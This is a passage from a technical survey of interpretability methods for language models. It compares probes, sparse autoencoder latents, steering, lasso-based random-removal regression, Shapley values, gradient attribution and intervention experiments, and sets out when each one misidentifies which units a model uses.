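| The unit is unrelated to the response when tested alone | the concept does not affect the unit | the unit does not affect the output |
| The unit improves the joint prediction | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| The unit adds nothing to the joint prediction | inconclusive | inconclusive |

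These rules assume that the tests can detect any kind of relationship and that effects never cancel exactly. The first conclusion about labels also requires the researcher to assign the concept at random, which is rarely possible with collected text. Without random assignment, a latent can appear to track the concept when it is responding to something else that differs between the texts. For example, the latent that separated AI-written texts from human ones was responding to full stops.

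A probe's choices don't even show which units contain information about a label. In an invented example, unit 1 is the sum of a text's sentiment and its length, which are independent, and unit 2 is the length alone. Sentiment is then exactly unit 1 minus unit 2. LARS correctly picks unit 1 and then unit 2, since the exact model needs both. But unit 2 contains no information about sentiment and only cancels the length in unit 1.

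For outputs, the main obstacle is a hidden common cause. In the rude-words example, the harmfulness of the requests was linked to the rude words and affected refusals through a neuron outside the recorded layer. Weichwald and colleagues note that assuming the recording includes every relevant variable would rule out such cases, but they call this assumption "rather strong".

### A complete layer has no hidden causes

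The assumption is far more plausible for an artificial network than for a brain. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that a network's input fully determines all its internal values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) illustrates this with a small network:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. The network has no internal randomness, and X and H₁ can influence Y only through H₂, so H₂ alone determines Y. An analyst who records all of H₂ therefore doesn't need to worry about a hidden common cause.

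Units in the same layer also can't affect one another during a single pass, so none of them affects the output through another. Suppose the rest of the network were linear, so that Y = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …, and the activations varied in every direction. Least squares would then recover each b exactly, and each coefficient would equal the change in the output from raising that unit's activation by 1 in the running network.

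Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a layer's activations may predict refusal accurately only because some concept in an earlier layer affects both. This would not be a problem with a complete layer and a correct model, because the earlier concept could affect the refusal only through the recorded activations. But researchers usually have only partial recordings and approximate models, and for these the objection is sound.

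A complete recording has to include the whole residual stream, the running vector that each part of the network reads and adds to. The MLP neurons of one layer are not enough, because the residual stream carries information past them. The response must also come from the network alone. A hallucination label doesn't qualify, because it depends on the correct answer as well as the model's answer.

### What goes wrong in practice

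**Omitted positions.** Many probes read a single position, often the last word of the prompt, but the output can depend on every position. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that a model attends to the same information at several positions, each with its own latents. In a preliminary check, removing one latent rarely changed the behaviour it was linked to. A refusal is also many words long, and the model processes each new word from the first layer upwards and can use the prompt's activations in every layer, so one layer's activations on the prompt don't fully determine the later words.

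Another difficulty with recording every position is that the columns far outnumber the prompts. With 3,584 entries per position, a prompt of 100 positions has 358,400 columns, and Tsatsos had only 450 prompts.

**Reconstruction error.** If the units are SAE latents, the regression omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, even though the rest of the network still receives it. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B left 22 to 27 percent of the variance unexplained, and a widely used public SAE left about 6 percent. Even a small unexplained part could matter, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect on the output.

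The layers after the recorded one are nonlinear, so a linear regression can credit the wrong unit. Suppose a unit in the recorded layer takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the output is its square. Another unit in the same layer is the absolute value of the first, but no later layer uses it. A linear regression gives the first unit a coefficient of 0 and the second a coefficient of 1, even though the model uses only the first. A nonlinear regression couldn't identify which unit the model uses either, because each unit predicts the output perfectly.

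**Exact collinearity.** With more columns than rows, a regression can usually fit any response perfectly, even a shuffled one. More prompts help only if they make the units vary separately. *Inferring functional connectivity through graphical directed information* describes the same problem in recordings of biological neurons. When neurons behave very similarly, methods that test one pair at a time tend to infer false connections, while methods that account for the rest of the network tend to miss real ones. More variable activity makes the true connections easier to find.

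A network's lack of internal randomness is useful because it rules out hidden causes within a complete layer, but it has the drawback that two units differ only when the input makes them differ.

In the earlier decoy example, least squares gives the decoy a coefficient of zero, and intervening on a network built this way would also show that the decoy has no effect. But the lasso always selects the decoy because of its sparsity penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, the lasso also drops both true causes, so they are in effect hidden again even though the analyst recorded them.

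Researchers seldom discuss such conditions. Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims require. They chose the papers deliberately, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

### Neurons that predict and neurons that change the output

Intervention experiments confirm that the best neurons for prediction are often not the best for changing the output. An early study, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), compared three ways to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. The first used the weights of Dalvi and colleagues' linear probe. The second used the greedy method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which assumes normal distributions. The third used mean difference, without a probe.

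Antverg and Belinkov tried each ranking with both probes to separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. They did this because the normal-distribution probe was sometimes more accurate with randomly ordered neurons, or even with the worst neurons first, than the linear probe was with the neurons it ranked highest. With few neurons, the greedy ranking was best, and even the linear probe did better with it than with its own ranking.

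They then changed the neurons' values while the model ran. For tense, they shifted the top neurons from their average on present-tense words towards their average on past-tense words, moving higher-ranked neurons further. An edit succeeded if it changed the attribute but kept the word, for example by turning "sleeps" into "slept". The table shows the share of successful edits at the point where editing more neurons stopped helping much, averaged over three layers.

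| Attribute | Linear probe's ranking | Greedy ranking | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 42%, 57 neurons | 34%, 113 neurons | 39%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 26%, 103 neurons | 18%, 93 neurons | 33%, 57 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 28%, 77 neurons | 24%, 80 neurons | 35%, 47 neurons |

The greedy ranking had been the best for small probes but was the worst for all three attributes. In the full set of experiments, mean difference usually performed best and needed fewer neurons, although it had not excelled at prediction.

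However, the experiment favored mean difference. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the mean-difference ranking picks the neurons for which this difference is largest, so changing those neurons alters the activation most almost by design. This bias has less effect on the comparison between the linear and greedy rankings, but the linear ranking also overlaps more with mean difference than the greedy one does. The experiment shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee influence, but it is weaker evidence that mean difference finds the neurons the model uses.

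### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) similarly distinguishes SAE latents that detect patterns in the input from those that promote particular words in the output. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, here by raising the value of one latent.

The first step in scoring a latent is to multiply its atom by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into word scores. This gives the 20 words the atom would most directly promote.

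- The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list.
- The output score measures how much steering promotes the list. The researchers raise the latent by ten times the largest latent value on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then take the best-ranked word on the list and record the increase in its probability, weighted by its rank.

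They scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third showed the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Few latents scored high on both.

A latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. A sparse probe for a word in the input would favour latents like the first, because all its selection rules depend on when units are active.

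Removing latents with low output scores made steering more effective. Without a filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the latent's list. When only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 were kept, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain from filtering arises because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words.

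AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, is a more independent test. It pairs each concept with a latent and scores the steered text on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions. On Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the average score 1.9-fold in layer 20, from 0.29 to 0.55, and 1.2-fold in layer 31, from 0.39 to 0.47. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain because they compare their results with lower scores published earlier, not with their own unfiltered results. Rejecting a latent also removes its concept from the test, so the remaining concepts may be easier.

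The model may still use a latent that has a low output score. The score measures whether a latent promotes a fixed list of words, and a latent in a middle layer could affect the output through several later steps without promoting those words.

### Four concepts with known labels

Mueller and colleagues tested detection and steering on the same concepts. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1, then trained probes and four types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

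For each concept value, such as "past tense", the researchers found the latent that correlated with it most in the training sentences. They then measured that correlation again on test sentences in which the concepts were independent. A latent selected for positive sentiment that actually tracked science would therefore correlate poorly with positive sentiment in the test sentences.

Probes identified the concepts best at training correlations up to 0.9. The performance of the probes and one type of SAE was steady up to 0.5 and then declined. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between pairs of activations, performed steadily throughout, but less well than the probes did at moderate correlations. A second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, gave broadly similar results. So moderate correlation between concepts does not necessarily prevent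 methods from detecting them.

Most SAE latents responded mainly to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Sparse probes generally improved until they used about ten latents, then gained little from more. An analyst who credits only the top latent would therefore miss much of the information about a concept, even one as simple as tense.

The sparse-probe comparison on Pythia-70M included two rules for selecting units. L1-penalised logistic regression did better with few units, but mean difference generally overtook it between five and ten units. Gurnee and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. The studies used different data and measures, so neither rule seems reliably better.

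To steer the model, Mueller and colleagues set the top latent for each concept value to five times its highest training activation. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other concepts.

| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
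|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Every average selectivity is below 1, so the unintended changes together were typically larger than the intended one. But they are summed over seven to nine other values, so at a selectivity of 0.25, a typical unintended change was roughly half the size of the intended one. Some latents were much more selective than average.

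Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons, so correlated training sentences can't be the main reason for the side effects. Interactions between latents don't explain them either, because steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A latent can cleanly detect one concept while its atom pushes the later layers towards several concepts.

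### Top-ranked latents are not the best for steering

Steering methods often use many latents at once and choose them by a statistical score. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four such scores, including mean difference and mutual information. The tasks were to make a model's text less toxic, control its sentiment, and settle conflicts between what it had learned and what the prompt stated. As they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off or declined.

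They also kept the 50 highest-ranked latents and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of these mixed sets steered better than the top 100. This suggests better sets exist, but the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one by luck. A stronger test would be to choose the winning set on some prompts and try it on new ones.

Their explanation is that SAEs often split a concept among several latents with similar atoms, and that some of these latents steer well despite a low score. Their method, neighbour-integrated selection, takes the top-ranked latents and adds the latents from a larger pool whose atoms are most similar to theirs, giving more similar neighbours more weight. This is almost the reverse of LARS, which tends to leave out near-copies.

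Neighbour-integrated selection improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, for reducing toxicity on Llama. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, it improved the success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Some of the gain may come from stronger steering. Similar atoms add up to a longer vector than unrelated ones, so adding neighbours pushes the activation further in one direction. Adding random latents was less effective, but that comparison doesn't control for the length of the summed vector.

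The latents themselves are better evidence that the ranking is unreliable. For reducing toxicity, the latent with the largest mean difference was described as "creativity and personal expression related to arts and design". Latents for anger and for vulgar sexual language ranked fourth and fifth. Similar atoms also weren't always related in meaning. For example, a latent for medical test results had a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.44 that responded to punctuation.

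### Steering is also an imperfect test of use

These studies use steering to check statistical selection, but a latent can steer a behaviour that it doesn't normally influence. Suppose the output is z + ReLU(x − 5), and x stays between 0 and 3 on ordinary inputs. The second term is zero on those inputs, so the model doesn't use x, but steering x to 10 raises the output by 5.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a likely case in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had selected a latent by how well its activity separated known from unknown names. It is more active when a question concerns a person, film, city or song the model doesn't know. Che and Li reproduced the published steering result, in which a strong push raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent.

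They then set the latent near the 95th percentile of its usual activations at the last position of the name. The share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Raising the latent far beyond its usual range at the same position added 12 points, still much less than 46, so part of the published effect probably came from steering at more positions.

Another test used pairs of questions that differed only in whether they used a common or a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, which also raised the value of a latent for known names. Copying that latent's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while copying the whole residual stream at the same position and layer raised it by 10.6 points. The residual stream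 at that position therefore held the relevant information, but this latent carried little of it.

Che and Li also measured how much of a natural difference in behaviour a unit accounts for. Installation copies a unit's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. A result of 1 means the edit reproduces or removes the whole difference. For comparison, they tested directions fitted to the average difference between known and unknown names, and a set of 147 latents for subject-verb agreement.

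| What they edited | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Latent for known names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 verb-agreement latents | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Selected units can account for nearly all of a behaviour, as the agreement latents do. The single latents account for little, and none of their four effects differed clearly from zero. But if a concept is spread over about ten latents, as Mueller and colleagues found, each latent may have only a small effect even though the model uses it.

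If removing a unit has little effect, the model may still use it, because other units may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* prefers steering to removal for this reason. Steering adds a signal instead of deleting one of several copies, so redundancy can't hide its effect. Steering is a good test of what a unit can do, but the unit's natural values are better evidence of what it normally does.

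Edits that use natural values can still mislead. Suppose the output includes the product of two units that are never active together on ordinary inputs. Setting one to a normal value while the other is active would change the output through a route the model never uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly warns that a successful edit can create an alternative route to the right output.

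*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted extra pathways in several models to test how easily researchers could detect such cases. One diagnostic caught 80 to 94 percent of the misleading successes when the planted pathway left visible signs in individual units, but at most 2.6 percent when the pathway worked within the normal range of activations.

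## Does measuring effects by intervention avoid the problem?

Interventions remove the cause of most of the errors described so far, because the researcher chooses which units change together instead of relying on correlations in the data. But they can still mislead. Two units that can replace each other may both look unimportant, several different sets of neurons may change the same answer, and setting a unit to an unusual value may disrupt the network in ways that have little to do with the unit's normal role.

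### Regression on random removals

In the prediction problem, each row was a prompt and each column held one unit's natural values. To measure effects, the researcher instead keeps the prompt fixed and runs the model many times, switching off a random selection of parts each time. Each row is now one run, and each column records whether one part was on (1) or off (0). Each row is called a mask, and the response is the model's output in that run.

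Because the masks are random, two units' columns are nearly uncorrelated even when the units' natural values agree closely. The natural values of the refusal neuron and its near-copy have a correlation of 0.99. Suppose that on one prompt the refusal score is 2 when the refusal neuron is on and 0 when it is off, whether or not the near-copy is on. Least squares over the four on-off combinations then gives the refusal neuron a coefficient of 2 and the near-copy a coefficient of 0.

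Greedy selection does no harm on such data. If the columns are exactly uncorrelated and every part is off equally often, forward selection, LARS and the lasso all pick the parts in order of effect size, because fitting one part doesn't change any other part's dot product with the residual.

### LIME and ContextCite

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is the best-known early example. It is designed to explain a single prediction of any classifier. It removes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the classifier's output for each altered version, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. It then uses the lasso path, for which the paper cites *Least Angle Regression*, to select a fixed number of words or patches, and refits their coefficients by least squares.

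LIME's masks are not quite independent, because LIME also randomly draws the number of parts to keep. Some versions keep nearly everything and others almost nothing, so before the weighting, any two columns have a correlation of about 1/3. An equal positive correlation between all pairs satisfies the irrepresentable condition, so it should do little harm in a large sample.

In one example, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94 percent accurate on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A regression on the posts would have found this association even if the classifier didn't use the word, but removing the word from a post tests whether the classifier uses it.

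*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to the documents a language model reads before it answers. It deletes each sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and measures the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. It then fits a lasso to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear model better than p because it has no upper or lower limit.

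Usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement, so a lasso needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

With so few runs, the columns are uncorrelated only on average. Among the 4,753 pairs of sentences, the largest chance correlation would typically be a little over 0.6, so an irrelevant sentence could still be selected instead of a relevant one. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) similarly warns that fitting a LIME explanation itself introduces uncertainty. More runs reduce this problem.

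Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, on question answering and summarisation, the method's scores from 32 runs matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. A sentence with a high score led to the answer but may not support it, because the model may have misread the sentence.

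### Removing parts of the network

Researchers have since applied this kind of regression to the internal parts of networks. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switched off a random 5 or 10 percent of a vision model's parts at a time and fitted ordinary least squares to the margin by which the model preferred the correct class. For a network with 2,306 filters they used 50,000 runs, so they had far more runs than filters and didn't need a sparse method. In all three networks they tested, the fitted effects predicted the results of new random removals better than one-at-a-time removal or gradient estimates did.

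Large language models are too slow for that many runs, so Bair, Xu and colleagues used the lasso in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between input positions. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. They switched off random sets of heads, measured accuracy on a task, and selected the five heads whose removal appeared to lower accuracy most. They preferred to balance the sets so that each head was off about equally often.

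The table compares this with two direct searches. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the five selected heads were removed.

| Method | Runs | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most damaging head, remove it, repeat | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Test each head once, take the top five | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
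| Lasso on balanced random masks | 100 or 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The lasso did nearly as well as the slowest search on swearing but much worse on rhyming. Its maths result also somewhat overstates its performance, because the average over three random seeds was 40.6 points. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only about one point, so the selected heads are fairly specific to maths.

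The lists are less reliable than one would expect from the accuracy figures. With 100 masks, the lasso recovered on average half of the two most damaging heads found by testing each head once, and a third of the top five. With 300 masks, it recovered two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads matter much for maths. Removing those two lowers the maths score by 35 points, and the rest of any top-five list is close to arbitrary. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified the same two heads, one attending to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is good independent evidence for them.

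*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a similar lasso with 200 masks, each removing about 5 percent of 1,152 heads. Each head is removed in only about ten runs, and a few pairs would be removed together six or more times by chance. The paper uses the result only to rank heads and doesn't assume they act independently.

### How Shapley values treat correlated inputs

When a method removes a feature, it has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement can reintroduce the data's correlations. Researchers have debated this choice mostly in connection with Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known.

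Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.95, and both equal 1 in the case being explained.

The conditional version replaces unknown inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. If x₂ becomes known first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.95, and x₁ then adds the remaining 0.05. If x₁ becomes known first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. The average credit over the two orders is 0.525 for x₁ and 0.475 for x₂.

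The interventional version draws unknown inputs from their overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs' values. Learning x₂ then leaves the expected output at 0, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, however those inputs are related in the outside world, so the effect of an input is what happens to the output when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. They point out that SHAP, a widely used software package, was justified by the conditional version but computed the interventional one as an approximation. They think SHAP was right to compute the interventional version and that its justification was mistaken.

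In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. In their first example, a model predicts loan defaults and applicants want to know what to change. Replacing each applicant's top-ranked features with average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking was interventional. The conditional ranking had credited features the model barely used.

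Their second example favours the conditional version. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso to it. Conditional values gave some of the credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped, so ranking genes by these values found more of the 40. Fitting an elastic net instead of a lasso also improved the ranking by interventional values, because an elastic net spreads the credit across correlated genes.

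The interventional version is the better default for finding which units a network uses, because the network itself is the object of study. The gene example is closer to asking which units carry information about a concept. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, in which changing one input also changes any inputs it causes. Interventions on a running network do this automatically, since removing an early unit changes everything later layers compute from it.

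*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They note that the conditional and interventional versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

### Gradients and attribution patching

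*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts the methods for crediting internal parts into three families: those that change parts directly, those that fit a linear model of the effects, and those that use gradients. Gradient methods are the cheapest, because one backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every unit at once. The gradient ∂F/∂a measures how fast the output F changes as a unit's value a rises slightly. The estimated effect of changing the value from a to a′ is

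(a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

Setting a′ to 0 estimates the effect of removing the unit as the negative of gradient times activation. Attribution patching instead takes a′ from a run on another prompt. For an SAE latent, ∂F/∂a is the dot product of the latent's atom with the gradient of F at the activation.

These estimates depend on how the network computes its output from the unit, not on how units vary together in the data. The near-copy has a gradient of zero because no later layer uses it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a similar example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Two coordinates are identical, but the model uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, while the gradient correctly predicts no change.

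They then compared gradients with probes on SAE latents from four language models, across eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When removing a latent changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe.

The probe's figures look worse than guessing, but they count every prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any latent that was active only at earlier positions. For three of the four models, about 30 to 40 percent of the latents had a noticeable gradient effect but almost no effect according to the probe. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that averaged over positions, but these still overstated the effects overall.

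Different methods also selected different latents. On new prompts, removing latents chosen by gradient changed the output more than removing latents chosen by correlation or probe weight, in every combination of model and task. So the gradient finds latents with large effects, but Guo and colleagues caution that a large effect doesn't make a latent the sole mechanism or a necessary one.

The estimates are also only as meaningful as the dictionary. If the atom for "short" has absorbed the direction for "starts with S", the gradient correctly measures the atom's effect, but an analyst relying on its label will credit the word instead of its first letter.

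A gradient describes only small changes. Guo and colleagues found that it matched the effect of small steps almost exactly. For steps as large as a latent's highest observed value, it nearly always gave the right direction of the effect. At five times that size, most estimates were off by more than half.

### When either of two units is enough

Gradients and single removals both fail when two units can replace each other. Suppose units a and b both have the value 1 and the output is min(1, a + b), so either unit alone produces the full output. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each unit's gradient is also zero, because a + b is well above 1. The opposite case is max(0, a + b − 1), where both units are needed to produce any output.

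| Measure of one unit's effect | Either unit is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove that unit alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 |
| Random removal of half the units | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random removal of 5 percent | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Shapley value, absent units set to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing each unit at random with probability one half gives two interchangeable units an effect of 0.5 each, because removing one matters only when the other is also off, which happens half the time. If any one of five units were enough, each would have an effect of only about 0.06.

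At a removal rate of 5 percent, even two components that back each other up get only 0.05 each. Low rates like those in the vision experiments and *See What I See* can therefore hide backups. A rate of one half would reveal them better, but a language model with half its heads removed would probably fail at everything. ContextCite can use one half because a text with missing sentences is still readable. Removing sentences one at a time would give a score of zero to both of two sentences that state the same fact, which may be one reason ContextCite could match or beat that method.

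A greedy search by removal has the same weakness as single removals. In its first round, it would choose any unit with a slight effect of its own over either of the two interchangeable units. Bair and colleagues used single removals as the ground truth when they measured how many heads the lasso recovered, so some of the apparent misses could be heads with backups.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a starting point, here zero, to the actual values, so they include the part of the line where the output still responds. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the simple gradient method did almost as well as integrated gradients at ranking the parts a model needs for verb agreement. But on four arithmetic tasks, the simple method scored 0.14, slightly below a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. A small gradient is therefore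 weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

In the table, units that replace each other and units that need each other both score 0.5, so telling them apart requires an interaction term. If a and b are now 1 for on and 0 for off, the output is a + b − ab when the units replace each other and ab when they need each other.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate such terms by fitting many small decision trees to the results of random masks. They call an interaction redundant when the parts together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and synergistic when they have more. In tests that masked parts of the input, the lasso's predictions stopped improving as they added runs, while ProxySPEX's kept improving. They also used both methods to choose many attention heads to switch off in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and ProxySPEX's choices preserved accuracy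 on history questions better than the lasso's.

Decision trees are also greedy, since they choose the split that helps most at each step. Butler and colleagues found that they work well when the parts of an important interaction also have effects individually or in smaller groups, and poorly otherwise. For finding a few strong heads, modelling interactions may not be worth the extra runs. Bair and colleagues got about the same loss in maths accuracy from a lasso with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads as from ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads.

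### Different sets of neurons can change the same answer

Even a successful intervention may not identify a unique set of units. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether a different set could produce it too.

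Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they have on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer flips if the model then ranks the first step's answer, Simba, above the correct one, Scar. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

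| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest set that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping sets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

In more than half of the flipped questions, an analyst could therefore have named either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons, and an intervention would have supported both. Yavuz cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who found several valid explanations for the same behaviour in small networks trained on toy tasks.

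These non-overlapping sets can each flip the answer without being backups for each other, because the neurons' effects were close to additive. Suppose Scar leads by 2 points and each of four neurons can shift the balance by 1.1. Any two of them would flip the answer, but all four contribute and none is a backup. This would also explain why such sets were more common when the correct answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where it led by less than 4 points, and for only 4 of the other 13, although Yavuz chose the 4-point cutoff after seeing some of the results.

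True backups would probably not have been among the 12 candidates, because Yavuz chose the candidates using gradient estimates and single interventions, which both give interchangeable units a score near zero.

The selected neurons kept their effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, and the ranking of the subsets barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On their own question, the neurons more than reversed the correct answer's lead, but on other two-step questions they typically removed only 9 to 18 percent of it. They are therefore tied to particular questions rather than forming a general mechanism for two-step reasoning. Part of their effect is plain disruption, because copying in values from an unrelated two-step question removed about 85 to 92 percent of the lead.

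### Values the network never normally produces

Shah and colleagues point out that setting a unit to zero shifts the activations away from their usual distribution, so the measured effect is that of the shift rather than of removing the unit.

Yavuz found a clear example in a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depends on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and the experiment found no sign that they carry information about a particular capital. An analyst who had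 only compared them with random neurons would have drawn the wrong causal conclusion despite having intervened.

Removing a head can also damage the model across tasks. Bair and colleagues found one head in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal lowered its scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on general benchmarks. The model then often repeated itself or returned the same program whatever the question. Their lasso sometimes selected heads like this, so they filtered them out before calling any head task-specific.

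Borrowing values from other prompts keeps each unit within its normal range, but the combination may still be unnatural. In the Shapley example, the interventional version may pair x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −2. With a correlation of 0.95, that x₂ is more than nine standard deviations from the value predicted from x₁. Chen and colleagues report that critics of the interventional version object to such impossible inputs.

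When two units always move together, some unnatural combinations are unavoidable, because finding out which unit the later layers use requires changing one without the other. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can agree on every natural activation and still respond differently to a change in a direction in which natural activations never vary, so no statistic computed from natural data alone can predict the effect of such a change. Small changes keep the network closer to its normal range, but they miss units whose effect is saturated, as when either of two units is enough on its own.

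## Which statistical checks make a selection more trustworthy?

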